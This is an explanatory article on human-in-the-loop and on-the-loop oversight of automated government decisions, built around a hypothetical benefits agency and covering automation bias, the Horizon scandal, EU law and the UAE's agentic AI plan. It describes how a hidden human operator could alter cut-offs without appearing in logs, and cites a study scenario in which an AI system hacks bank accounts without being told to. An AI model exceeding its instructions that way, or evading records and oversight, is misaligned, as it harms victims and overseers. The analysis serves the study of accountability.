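# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight, and hidden control of automated government decisions

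## How a government decision is automated and where people can affect it

Automated decision-making in government means using software to make decisions about particular people or firms, or to produce scores and recommendations that officials use to decide. Public bodies use it for welfare, housing and immigration, among other things. The software does not have to be artificial intelligence. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also includes software that follows fixed rules or ordinary programmed logic.

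Governments that defend automated decision systems usually point to a person who oversees them. Under human-in-the-loop oversight, no decision takes effect until a person has contributed to it, for example by approving it. Under human-on-the-loop oversight, the system decides by default, and a person can stop, change or reverse what it does. Both terms describe an official near the end of the process, but other people can affect the result much earlier. Some of them could in principle steer it while the official, the claimant and the courts all believe they are dealing with a machine. How they could do this, and how others could find out, depends on how the decision is made.

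### One claim, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims for housing support a month. It has one automated eligibility system and five reviewing officials, the public servants who approve or supervise the system's decisions in their own names. A private company, the provider, built and maintains the system. The agency is the deployer because it uses the system under its own legal authority. If the five officials approve every claim, each handles 2,000 a month. If they spend all of their 150 monthly working hours on this, they have four and a half minutes per claim.

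The law in this example entitles every household with an income below 1,500 a month to a payment. The system checks that limit. It also compares the declared income with the tax office's figure, scores the mismatch from 0 (nothing odd) to 100 (very suspicious), and refuses any claim that scores 70 or more. One household declares 1,400, the tax office's figure is 1,470, and the mismatch scores 45. Both figures are under the limit, so the household should get the payment.

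Parliament set the income limit but did not vote on the cut-off of 70. The agency's managers asked for a fraud check, the provider's developers decided what counts as suspicious, and somebody in one of the two organisations picked the cut-off. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that much of the judgement happens at this stage, because other people have already fixed the objectives, weights and trade-offs by the time a reviewer sees an output. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, start their map of the process with procurement and the definition of the problem, where the managers who commission a system matter most.

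The next place people can affect the decision is the data. The household supplies one income figure and the tax office supplies the other, though a clerk may type one of them in by hand. Supplying that figure is the household's main chance to influence the result before an appeal. The mismatch model also learned from older claims that somebody selected and cleaned, and Cobbe and colleagues point out that even routine choices, such as how to fill in a missing value, can change a model's output. Someone who can edit the tax figure on its way to the agency can change the result without touching the software.

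People choose the software version and its settings before the system computes a result, and nobody acts during the computation. At the invented agency, the provider's maintenance staff can change both the version and the settings.

The official then sees the result in a form chosen by whoever designs the screen. The screen might show only "refuse: income mismatch", or it might also show the score and the two income figures, which would let the official notice that both are under the limit. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service ran a system that sorted job seekers into three groups. According to the EDPS, the form of its output made it hard for advisers to judge whether the result was accurate or fitted the individual case. Written explanations do not necessarily help. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) warns that a system's own explanation of a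 decision may not reflect the real basis for it but can still look authoritative.

The reviewing official now approves the refusal or enters an override, which records a departure from what the system decided or recommended. Formally, this is a human decision. The EDPS considers the process effectively automated if officials accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people make under the influence of a system's recommendations.

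Last, the system writes a file with the date, the result and the official's name. An auditor from inside or outside the agency will work from that file, perhaps years later. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, published by Tech Policy Press, notes that such files show that a person approved the result, but not whether approval was the only practical option. Cobbe and colleagues want records of what actually happened, because daily practice tends to differ from the official procedure. They also warn that incomplete records can lead investigators to look in the wrong place. This helps anyone who wants to hide their part in a decision.

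### The hidden operator

A hidden operator is a person or group that changes the results of an automated system without the official record showing that they did. The record instead attributes the results to the system or to its ordinary reviewers, such as the official who signed the decision.

The power does not have to be technical. It can come from a maintenance password, write access to the tax data, or a friendly engineer at the provider who takes instructions by phone. Having the power proves little by itself, because many people at any agency could change a setting but never do.

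A person is absent from the record when it omits what they did, so even a famous person can be absent. A minister appears in public records every day, but if he rings the provider and has the cut-off moved, that call is not in the record. A technician who takes a bribe to move the cut-off is corrupt but not hidden if her name and the change both appear in the log, because an auditor who reads it will find her.

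When a result carries a system's name and an official's signature, it seems fully explained, which keeps people from looking for a hidden operator. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on automation, calls the human who absorbs the blame for a system outside their control a "moral crumple zone". Tech Policy Press adds that an institution that blames such a person can switch to claiming that the system acted alone when that suits it better, and both accounts leave out a hidden operator. A government can also make a machine's role as decision-maker part of its public image, as Albania did when it gave an AI system the title of minister.

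The closest idea in philosophy is probably "agency laundering", which Rubel, Castro and Pham define in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). In their example, a department chair wants to abolish a subject and could do it herself. To avoid angering her colleagues, she gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows agree with her, then says that the committee decided. By their definition, someone launders her agency when she is morally responsible for something, gives another person or process a causal part in it, and credits that person or process with qualities such as neutrality or reliability. This obscures how much she caused, so she fails to account properly for what happened.

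Much of this is also true of the hidden operator, but the two ideas differ. Everybody can know that the chair appointed the committee. She conceals how far the outcome was hers, and she never has to tamper with anything because she knows in advance what the committee will do. An agency head who openly buys a strict eligibility system and then blames it for the refusals is in the same position. The agency head would be a hidden operator only if the record omitted her part in the results.

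Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat the developers and deployers of decision systems as agents of the public who may serve themselves instead. They argue that two common reasons for keeping a system secret, protecting trade secrets and preventing people from "gaming" it, can both shield self-serving choices. They also distinguish deliberate secrecy from the technical difficulty of understanding a complex model. That distinction matters here because changing a 70 to a 40 is easy to understand, so the change stays hidden only if people can't see it. Still, a gap in the records is weak evidence of concealment, since the people responsible may never have thought to write something down, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity".

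### "The computer decided"

An institution can tell a person only that "the system has decided", even when it could find out the reasons. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases where the person affected cannot see how the system reached its output, though the institution may be able to. If people accept the answer, nobody asks who set the cut-off, a question that could expose a hidden operator.

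Courts can also accept a computer's output without proof that it is reliable. Throughout the British Post Office prosecutions, English law presumed that a computer worked properly unless someone showed otherwise. The Post Office prosecuted the sub-postmasters who ran its branches after Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting software, showed money missing from their accounts. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* explains that the Post Office did not have to prove Horizon reliable. The accused could not prove the software faulty, and the Post Office did not disclose the bugs it knew about to them. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports over 900 incorrect prosecutions. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) concludes that the bugs produced illusory gains and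 losses, and that a number of Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew this.

The Inquiry attributes the false figures to bugs, errors and defects, so none of this is evidence of a hidden operator. But the case shows how long deference to a system can last. The prosecutions began in 2000, and litigation established Horizon's unreliability only in 2019. The same deference would presumably have protected anyone who deliberately falsified branch accounts. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes a presumption of correctness there too, which left recipients to disprove their debts.

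It is less clear whether the wider public excuses people because a machine was involved. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 participants a story in which a user asks an AI system to make money and the system hacks bank accounts without being told to. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. In one version of a second experiment, the user also ordered the hacking, and participants rated the user at 82 and the AI at 62. In a further experiment, participants also judged the system's developer highly causal, despite the developer's distance from the harm. So people do see the person behind a machine as the main cause when they know that person chose the means, and a hidden operator depends on them not knowing.

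*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants did not hold public bodies to a lower standard when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, which counts against the idea that an agency can escape blame by automating. They did assign less responsibility when the algorithm came from outside the agency than when the agency had developed it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews studies of automated driving with conflicting results. One team found that people blamed the machine less than the human, and another found that they blamed it more.

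Saying "the computer decided" probably protects agencies poorly. It may protect individuals in or near them much better, because blaming "the agency" or "the algorithm" does not yet single out any person.

### Four histories of one refusal

The invented agency sends the household with the score of 45 a letter refusing its claim because of an income mismatch. The file shows that the system refused the claim and one of the five officials approved the refusal. The refusal is wrong, and at least four quite different sequences of events could explain it.

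Someone with the provider's maintenance password may have acted as a hidden operator by lowering the cut-off for the household's district from 70 to 40, leaving no entry in the log, and restoring the cut-off to 70 at the end of the month.

Or a technician may have loaded an old settings file, in which the cut-off was still 40, while restoring the system after an update. This is an honest error, and she may not know she made it. The case is less clear if a colleague later notices the error and says nothing because the lower spending suits the agency. He falls just outside the definition of hidden control because he changes nothing, but he still bears some responsibility.

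In another version of the case, the minister publicly announced last month that the cut-off would fall to 40 to fight fraud. The refusal is still wrong, because the household qualifies under the law on either income figure, but the household knows whose decision to challenge in court or at an election. Openly stated aims can be as partisan as concealed ones. *AI in Government* (2025), by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on the site Schneier on Security, describes a tool that the US Department of Government Efficiency intended to use to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Schneier and Sanders object to the ideological aims that proponents of such projects state openly.

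The awkward cases are changes that a government announces without describing their content, such as "a new anti-fraud tool" with no mention of any cut-off. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that opaque systems can hide value choices that belong in democratic politics. It proposes that agencies describe, in the administrative record, how they settled the weights, the tolerated error rates and the trade-offs. Only an announced cut-off, such as 40, would then have a paper trail.

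Finally, it is possible that nobody changed the cut-off. Suppose the provider retrains the mismatch model every month on past claims and counts each past refusal as a proven false claim. Few refused households appeal, so the model comes to treat small gaps as a sign of fraud, and the household's score gradually rises from 45 to 72. Santoro imagines a city platform with a similar problem. It sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents, the extra police record more incidents, and no single official can fully explain how the system resolved its trade-offs. The people who chose to retrain the mismatch model this way should answer for that choice, even though they did not steer the result.

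Neither the household's letter nor the reviewing official's screen shows which of these happened. An investigator would need a record of every change to the cut-off and who made it, the successive versions of the model, and whatever the agency had announced. Even then, the deliberate change might be hard to distinguish from the accident, because a careful hidden operator would make the change by loading the old settings file.

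## Approving each decision or supervising a running system

At the invented benefits agency, five officials approve every decision on a claim. The agency could instead let the system pay or refuse claims by itself while the officials watch it. Either way, the agency could truthfully say that people oversee the system, but the officials would have quite different options for dealing with a wrong refusal.

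### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the two arrangements by what would happen without the person. They call someone in the loop a "gate", because the process cannot effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. Someone on the loop is a "switch", because that person is not needed for a decision but can prevent, change or override it, or change the process itself.

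One way to apply this definition is to ask what would happen if all five officials stayed home for a week. They are in the loop if claims would pile up and no letters would go out, and at most on the loop if the letters would go out anyway. Read strictly, the definition concerns one particular person, and no single official is necessary here because any of the five can approve a claim. It therefore works better for the role of approving official than for the individuals who hold that role.

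An official whose sign-off is mandatory is therefore in the loop, even if she clicks "approve" 2,000 times a month without reading anything. Each letter still needs her click, and the term describes that requirement rather than how well she checks.

An official on the loop who reviews a refusal and lets it stand makes no causal difference to it. Baum and Laux still think her supervision serves a purpose, because she would have stopped a defective decision. If she intervenes, she becomes necessary for that one result, but the system would have decided all the other claims without her.

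Some people described as overseers are neither in the loop nor on it. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm. The group was therefore not on the loop by Baum and Laux's definitions.

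The two terms have a long history in the debate on autonomous weapons. A human is in the loop if the weapon fires only on an operator's order, and on the loop if it fires unless the operator calls it off. Baum and Laux note that this distinction bears directly on whether a use of force is lawful. Checking decisions after they take effect makes more sense for benefits than for weapons, because an agency can at least pay a wrongly refused household later.

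### One step on an older scale

Engineers have long ranked automated systems by how much authority the machine has. On a scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, a level 5 computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out automatically. These levels are one step apart on the scale, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between them, because a required approval is a gate the decision must pass, while a chance to veto is a switch the person can use to stop it. They offer this distinction as a complement to such scales.

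A single setting could make this change at the agency. Suppose a manager responds to a backlog by having the approval screen changed so that any claim left for 48 hours counts as approved. The officials keep their job titles and the same button, but the system now decides by default. If the file is marked "approved" either way, an auditor can't tell whether an official acted.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) draw the line elsewhere in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. They model the system as an oracle machine, a theoretical computer that can pause and put a question to an outside source, in this case a person. They distinguish setups by how far the person's answers can alter the output. In "trivial monitoring", which they class as on the loop, the person can only let the output through or stop it. In an "endpoint action", the machine hands over once and the person's answer becomes the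 output. In an "involved interaction", the two pass work back and forth with no fixed limit.

Their example is a route planner. A driver might accept or reject a single suggested route, or choose among several. The driver might instead say "I want to visit my sibling" and answer the planner's questions until it suggests a route, or perhaps a train.

The two approaches therefore disagree about an official who can only approve or block each refusal of a payment. Baum and Laux would place her in the loop, because no refusal goes out without her approval. Chiodo and colleagues would place her on the loop, because she can't put a decision of her own into the result, such as awarding the payment. "Human in the loop" is a poor description of an official's powers unless the agency also says what she can do besides approve.

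Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the person more chances to catch a problem, though they accept that it makes the outcome less predictable. They also argue that the easier an arrangement is for people to interpret, the harder it is to assign responsibility clearly.

### What a supervisor can still change

Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of on-the-loop supervision. In synchronous supervision, a person watches the system in real time and can stop or change a decision before it takes effect. In asynchronous supervision, a person reviews logs or audits after decisions have taken effect, and can then adjust the settings or have the model retrained. In anticipatory supervision, a person sets limits before the system makes decisions, then revises them after seeing how it behaves.

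The first two modes differ in whether the official can still stop a decision, not in how many hours pass. If the agency holds all its refusals until Friday and an official reviews them before the letters go out, she is supervising in real time by this definition. If the letters go out at once and she reads the log an hour later, she is supervising after the fact.

Suppose the household with the mismatch score of 45 makes its claim during the month when the cut-off is 40. A real-time supervisor could stop the system from refusing the claim. Someone reviewing the log afterwards could discover the wrong cut-off and restore it to 70, which protects later claimants but leaves this household to appeal. A limit set in advance might bar the system from refusing anyone whose declared income and tax-office income are both under 1,500. That would prevent the refusal without anyone looking at the claim,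 as long as nobody had tampered with the limit.

Almost any design choice limits what a system does later, so Baum and Laux need a way to tell anticipatory supervision from ordinary design. They count limits as supervision only if the limits concern a live process in a particular setting and can be revised based on results. The provider's original definition of "suspicious" is therefore ordinary design if the agency can never revisit it.

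The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before an output does harm. But some systems act too fast for that. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car whose driver must confirm lane changes and can override the route. The driver can't intervene in emergency braking while it happens, but may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. They think people could also set limits in advance for AI agents, which carry out series of actions by themselves. Such limits may still work when the agents act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to watch or review their actions.

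The EDPS warns agencies against assuming that a system will hand difficult cases to a person, because a system may detect high uncertainty and still have no mechanism for passing the case on. It wants an automated welfare system to alert an official when, for example, income records conflict with the declared income. This would cover the invented household, whose two income figures differ slightly. The official would have to approve the claims that the system hands over, but could at most step in to stop the rest. Whoever decides how large a conflict triggers the alert largely controls which claims an official sees.

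### Four and a half minutes or ninety

If the five officials approve all 10,000 claims, they have four and a half minutes for each, enough to read the screen and perhaps open one other record. In the same working hours, they could instead check a 5% sample of 500 claims and spend 90 minutes on each. That would give an official time to check both income figures at their source, find out which cut-off applied and telephone the household.

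With sampling, nobody looks at the other 9,500 claims. If the agency draws the sample at random, the household with the score of 45 has a one-in-twenty chance of a review. Sampling works better for errors that form a pattern. If someone lowered the cut-off in one district and caused 200 wrong refusals, the sample would include about ten of them on average, and an official with 90 minutes for each might well notice that all ten households were entitled to the payment. If the officials have to approve each decision instead, they see all 200 refusals, but spread among five people and thousands of other claims.

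The agency could also require approval only for refusals, so that officials are in the loop for those decisions alone. If the system refuses 1,000 of the 10,000 claims, the officials have 45 minutes for each refusal. This seems a sensible way to protect the households with most to lose, but it would not stop someone from making the system pay their friends, because those payments would not need an official's approval.

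Sampling is also vulnerable to whoever draws the sample. A technician who has altered claims in one district can keep officials from spending any of their 90 minutes on them if she can leave that district out of the sample.

### What European law asks for

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux report that people widely read this as requiring a human in the loop. They argue that a perfunctory approval step can satisfy the article's wording, so the official who clicks "approve" 2,000 times a month might be enough.

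In the *SCHUFA* case, as Baum and Laux summarise it, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can constitute an automated decision. The ruling makes it harder to consider only the final human approval when judging whether a decision is automated. If the same reasoning covered the invented agency's mismatch score, the automated decision might be made before an official opened the file. Baum and Laux leave open which scores legally count as decisions.

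In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a British police force, introduced a system that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should oversee the system as if it operated autonomously. It offers this as practical guidance, not as an interpretation of the law.

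Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires that, once its duties apply, people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system, can intervene if necessary, and does so to reduce the risks from AI substantially. A person can be in the loop without meeting any of these conditions. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-run on-the-loop arrangement under Article 14 may protect people better than the human presence that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to demand.

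That is plausible if the supervisor works in real time. A supervisor who only audits last month's decisions may greatly improve the system, but the household has already received its refusal letter. If a person must approve each decision, at least one person could have stopped that particular refusal. Baum and Laux also say they are not trying to explain the AI Act's own terms, so their reading does not settle what Article 14 requires.

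Baum and Laux accept that the same official could both approve decisions and oversee the system, but they see a conflict, since she would be judging a process she helps to run. They suggest having someone independent look at patterns across many decisions, and showing the approver where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

People can also become less independent of a system as they work with it. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has long used a system that warns of danger in intensive care. The clinician can overrule the system, but has learned from it what danger looks like. A benefits official who has seen thousands of mismatch scores might also come to find a score of 45 suspicious, even though it has no such meaning in law.

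### The United Arab Emirates' plan

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, as saying that AI now "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister of digital transformation, call the plan reckless and say the AI is supposed to do all this "without human intervention".

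The official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, is more ambiguous. Sheikh Mohammed uses the words "without human intervention" to describe what AI models can do today, but he says the plan aims for "autonomous execution and decision-making", which would put officials on the loop at most. He also says AI will "support decisions", which could leave the decisions with officials.

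The announcement puts Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the deputy prime minister, in charge of overseeing the project and creates a taskforce to carry it out. It includes no step at which an official approves or can veto an individual decision. It says the government will assess ministers partly on how fast they implement the new standards. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh object to judging ministries by speed of adoption. Doing so gives ministers some reason to prefer supervising a running system to approving each decision, because approvals take time. In May the Cabinet put ministers and heads of agencies in charge of teams that will set targets and measure progress. The official account of that meeting, Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, also mentions no review of individual cases.

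The first agents sound more modest. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes agents for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The procurement agent supports purchasing teams, and the customer service agent finds information for staff. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that the 50% target is achievable if it includes services that AI merely assists. In August, officials at a government workshop worked from the principle "human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) from the state news agency, WAM.

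In October, Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, described a central system that every federal agent must connect to and that logs everything the agents do, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. AI systems and people audit the agents continuously. He also said that about 70% of government services can tolerate some use of AI, while the risk of error in the other 30% is too high. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reports that he also bars agents from making decisions that could affect a person's livelihood. He gives passport renewal as an example of a suitable task.

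In Baum and Laux's terms, the livelihood rule and the excluded services are limits set in advance. The audits are supervision after the fact, unless an auditor can halt an action before it takes effect. At the same event, Gabon's digital minister, Mark-Alexandre Doumba, called for agentic systems to include permission levels and a way to reverse agents' actions, according to WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026).

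The livelihood rule would be a strong safeguard if the government applied it broadly, but it is hard to say which services it covers. A tax audit can ruin a small business, and someone who works abroad may lose a job over a delayed passport. Much therefore depends on how officials classify the services. The Cabinet approved a full strategy in November, and WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists its targets, which include cutting the time government operations take by at least half. The report does not describe a role for human review, so it remains unclear in which services officials will approve each decision, supervise a running system, or do neither.

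### Where a hidden operator fits

Baum and Laux do not discuss concealed control, but extending their definitions to it suggests that a hidden operator could affect decisions in the same way as someone in or on the loop, without being recorded in either role.

Suppose an engineer at the provider holds back every claim from one district until a friend of the minister texts him an answer. Those claims can't be decided without her text, so she is in the loop. The official who then reviews and approves each result is in the loop too. Baum and Laux's definition requires the official's contribution to be necessary, but other people's can be necessary as well. The agency can truthfully say that an official approved every decision, even though the minister's friend chose the results in that district.

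A hidden operator with the maintenance password could also watch the results as they come in and reverse the few he cares about before the official sees them. The system would have decided those claims without him. Baum and Laux call this position "corrective", but the term describes his place in the process and does not mean that he improves anything.

The technician who secretly lowers the cut-off to 40 is harder to classify. Like an anticipatory supervisor, she acts before the claims arrive. Baum and Laux hold that such influence affects the process and cannot make a person necessary for an individual decision. Yet the household with the score of 45 would have been paid if she had left the cut-off alone, so she matters more to an explanation of that refusal than the official who approved it.

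In all three cases, the file can show the same official's approval. A log of the system's own actions, like the one Al Olama describes, would probably miss the text message. It would expose the other two people only if it also recorded changes people make to results and settings.

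## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

At the invented agency, the official who approved the decision to refuse the household could have stopped it before the letter went out, just by noticing that a household with an income under 1,500 was about to lose a payment it was legally entitled to. She didn't need to know that the cut-off had dropped to 40, which nothing in the file would have shown.

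People often miss such things because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes two kinds of mistake it causes. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, as the official does if she approves the refusal with both incomes on her screen. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when an official lets a fraudulent claim through because its mismatch score was low.

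### How an official comes to approve a wrong refusal

The file opens with the word "refuse", so the official learns the system's answer before she has formed her own view. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists anchoring bias among the obstacles to good oversight. People are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before they form their own.

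The screen shows "income mismatch" as the reason, which draws the official's attention to the gap between the two income figures, even though the gap has no bearing on whether the household qualifies. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Risk scores seemed to make them give risk more weight relative to other considerations, and people tend not to realise this. The official may likewise spend her time on whether the gap looks suspicious and never ask whether the household is entitled to the money.

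If she does ask, she can only check the answer against the evidence she has. Suppose someone raised the tax office's figure from 1,470 to 1,570 on its way to the agency. One of the two figures would then be over the limit, and careful reading would only make her more confident in the refusal. To catch the change, she would need to get the figure from the tax office by a separate route. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, describes a similar dependence in EU law. According to the analysis, a deployer's overseers seem to be responsible for checking a system's accuracy against the level its provider expects, so the provider supplies both the system and the standard used to check it.

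A call to the tax office might take 18 minutes, which is all the time the reviewer has for four claims. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks make people more likely to rely too heavily on automated advice.

Disagreeing with the system may also take her more work than agreeing. She can approve with one click, but to override she may have to write a justification and get a supervisor's consent. These requirements may well prevent bad overrides, and Green lists them among existing measures that researchers should evaluate. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for officials to rely on a system. An official can therefore approve a wrong refusal without being lazy or corrupt.

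### What 41 policies expect of her

Green collected 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. He looked for recent laws and bills, official guidance, and documents about controversial risk-scoring tools in the United States, so his counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide. He defines oversight narrowly, as human judgement about a specific prediction or decision, so his criticism applies more to the official who approves claims than to a colleague who audits a sample of them.

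Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Like Baum and Laux, Green objects that a perfunctory human approval can be enough to avoid such restrictions. He adds that in the most contentious government systems, a person usually already makes the final decision. Many of the laws also let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision. This relies on people the decision has already harmed to request a review, and they may not know that they can.

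Another 14 documents emphasise human discretion. Ten of these concern American risk-scoring tools, including COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no point in consulting it if it must not change any.

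The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of them defines it precisely, but Green finds three common elements: the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information. He doubts any of these helps much. Reviewers who can disagree usually do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice, even when the explanations have no basis in how the system works. Automation bias also persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

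Green concludes that people can't reliably do the job these policies give them, and that the policies then make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame to the staff who operate them. He describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed its operators. The chief said the investigation had failed, not the facial recognition, although he also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the operators, and wants agencies to justify a system publicly before they may use it.

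In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, modelled on "greenwashing", for this kind of reassurance. People humanwash when they mention a human in the loop to make a system look good and leave out its possible downsides. Wilson and colleagues also dislike the word "loop". In a robot's control loop, information travels from sensors to a controller and instructions travel back, but a decision about a person doesn't routinely return to where the information came from. They suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and whether research demonstrates it.

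That question seems more useful than the complaint about the metaphor. Baum and Laux's gates and switches give "in the loop" and "on the loop" a clear meaning, but an agency can describe its gate accurately without knowing how many wrong refusals pass through it.

### What researchers had found by 2024

Some early evidence comes from officials at work. Green reports that London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges disagreed with their risk-scoring tools much more readily, but often to detain defendants whom the tool recommended for release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In both settings, the officials' mistakes tended to go against the suspect or defendant. If benefits officials behave similarly, a hidden operator might find it easier to get wrong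 refusals past them than wrong payments, but evidence from police and judges alone isn't enough to show that they do.

Green also summarises experiments he ran with Chen in 2019, in which algorithmic advice could make people's predictions more accurate. But people were usually wrong about when to depart from the advice, and they showed racial bias in how they used it.

This makes the number of overrides a poor measure of oversight. European and British data protection guidance warns that if officials agree with a system too often, the decision may count as solely automated. But suppose the invented system refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and an official overrides one refusal in ten at random. Her 100 overrides look like active supervision, but on average they correct only five of the 50 wrongful refusals and pay 95 households that don't qualify.

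In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on whether overseers stop a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to return. The researchers then trained models to predict how well applicants would do. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality. The "generic" models used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less.

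Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The researchers told participants whether their model took account of gender and nationality, and paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals followed the fair models no more often than the discriminatory ones, and they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice. The researchers therefore report algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it would help, rather than automation bias.

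Yet the advice still changed the results. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With a fair model that preference disappeared, and with a generic model they favoured men. In its own account of the study, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This is worrying for hidden control because the advice had this effect even though the reviewers were not especially obedient. A hidden operator who wants more refusals in one district doesn't need officials to accept every recommendation, because small influences on individual claims add up.

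Gaudeul and colleagues also cite research showing that people rely on AI more when it supports what they already believe. In one experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform badly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

Wilson and colleagues describe a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. They did worse on decision tasks but better on tasks that involved creating something. They also did worse when the AI alone outperformed the human, and better when it didn't.

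Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes doesn't follow from the comparison alone. If a system is right 95% of the time, an official 80%, and the two together 90%, the combination is less accurate than the system alone but more accurate than the official alone. Whether the official's approval is a safeguard or a source of new errors therefore depends on whether the system or the official was deciding before.

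### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not settled whether people trust automated advice too much or too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. The cadets' training and experience may have helped them resist incorrect advice, but did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice.

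Neither percentage measures how often an agency's officials will approve a wrong refusal, especially after they have approved thousands of correct ones. Spatola reports that, in his own research, people came to rely more on AI that gave them direct answers than on AI that helped them deliberate. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, the people who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece and gives no effect sizes. If the result holds in government offices, officials would be less likely to notice a hidden operator's interference if it began a few months after a new system was introduced, once they had come to trust it.

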